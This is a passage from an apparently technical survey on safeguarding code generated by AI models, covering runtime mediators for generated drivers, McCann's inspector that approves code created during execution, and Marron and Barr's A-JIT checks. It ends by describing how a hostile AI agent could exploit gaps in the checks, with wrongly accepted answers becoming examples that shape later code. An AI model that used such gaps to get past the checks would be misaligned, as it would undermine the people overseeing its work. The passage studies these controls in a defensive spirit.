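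The incomplete hardware model is a better reason. A proof about a driver depends on assumptions about how the device behaves, and the proof can't reveal whether they are wrong. The mediator needs only a list of possible results and can stop the system when a result isn't on the list. But it still relies on the device to carry out commands correctly. If the disk is told to write to block 100 but writes to block 200 and reports success, the mediator can't detect the error.

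Mediation also needs less work for each new version of a driver, because verification requires a new proof each time, while the mediator stays the same as long as the specification does. How much work this saves depends on how hard it is to prove a driver correct. But the mediator delays every command, and without measurements nobody can tell whether a generated driver would still be faster than an ordinary one with the checks in place. Hu and colleagues also don't claim that their trusted base is smaller than a verifier's.

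The two methods work well together. People can prove the mediator correct because it is fixed and they wrote it themselves. Proofs about the driver are then optional. They make its proposals more likely to pass, and a mistake in such a proof wastes time but doesn't cause data loss.

### Code written during execution

A checked program can create a new risk if it requests more code from a model while running. Many languages have an instruction, often called `eval`, that runs data as a program. By default, the new code does not go through the check that the original program passed.

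In *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems*, McCann (2026) treats starting new code as an effect that needs permission, like sending a message. In MashinTalk, his language for AI workflows, a program can freely build and edit a description of another program, because a description cannot do anything. To run the described program, it must submit the description to a trusted inspector, which checks, among other things, that the new code uses only permitted abilities and approved AI models. The approval includes a hash of the description, which ties the approval to the exact code inspected.

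McCann's main theorem is that no sequence of operations on descriptions can start a program without the inspector's approval. Operations on descriptions have no effects, and starting a program requires an effect. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theorem. The theorem depends on the language having no other way to run code. McCann leaves open whether the design would work in general-purpose languages, many of which have other ways to run code.

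McCann acknowledges that the inspector checks what the code may use, not what it computes. A generated program that returns the first element of a list instead of the largest needs no special abilities, so it passes. The inspector is therefore good at enforcing isolation, the first assumption of the sorting wrapper, but the answers still need a separate check.

*A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026) describes a system that at least partly checks answers. A programmer leaves a marked hole in a program, with a postcondition and optionally some examples. When a run reaches the hole, the system looks for a matching example. If there is none, an AI agent supplies either an answer for that input or code for the missing function. The programming language, Bosque, prevents the new code from having side effects.

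The system checks each answer when it arrives, so the generator can supply an answer for a single input. Correctness then depends entirely on the check. In one example, the missing function converts a weather forecast from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The types require the low temperature not to exceed the high one, and the postcondition covers only forecasts without rain. These checks catch an answer with the two temperatures swapped, but they would accept an incorrect range of 0 to 1 °C for a day between 58 and 80 °F.

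A-JIT is so far mainly a vision of how such software could work, and Marron and Barr do not assume a hostile agent. With a hostile agent, it would be dangerous that the system, once it has enough of the agent's answers, uses them as examples for writing the permanent function. If no person has reviewed those answers, the agent is writing its own specification, and a wrong temperature that passed the checks once becomes a requirement for all later code.
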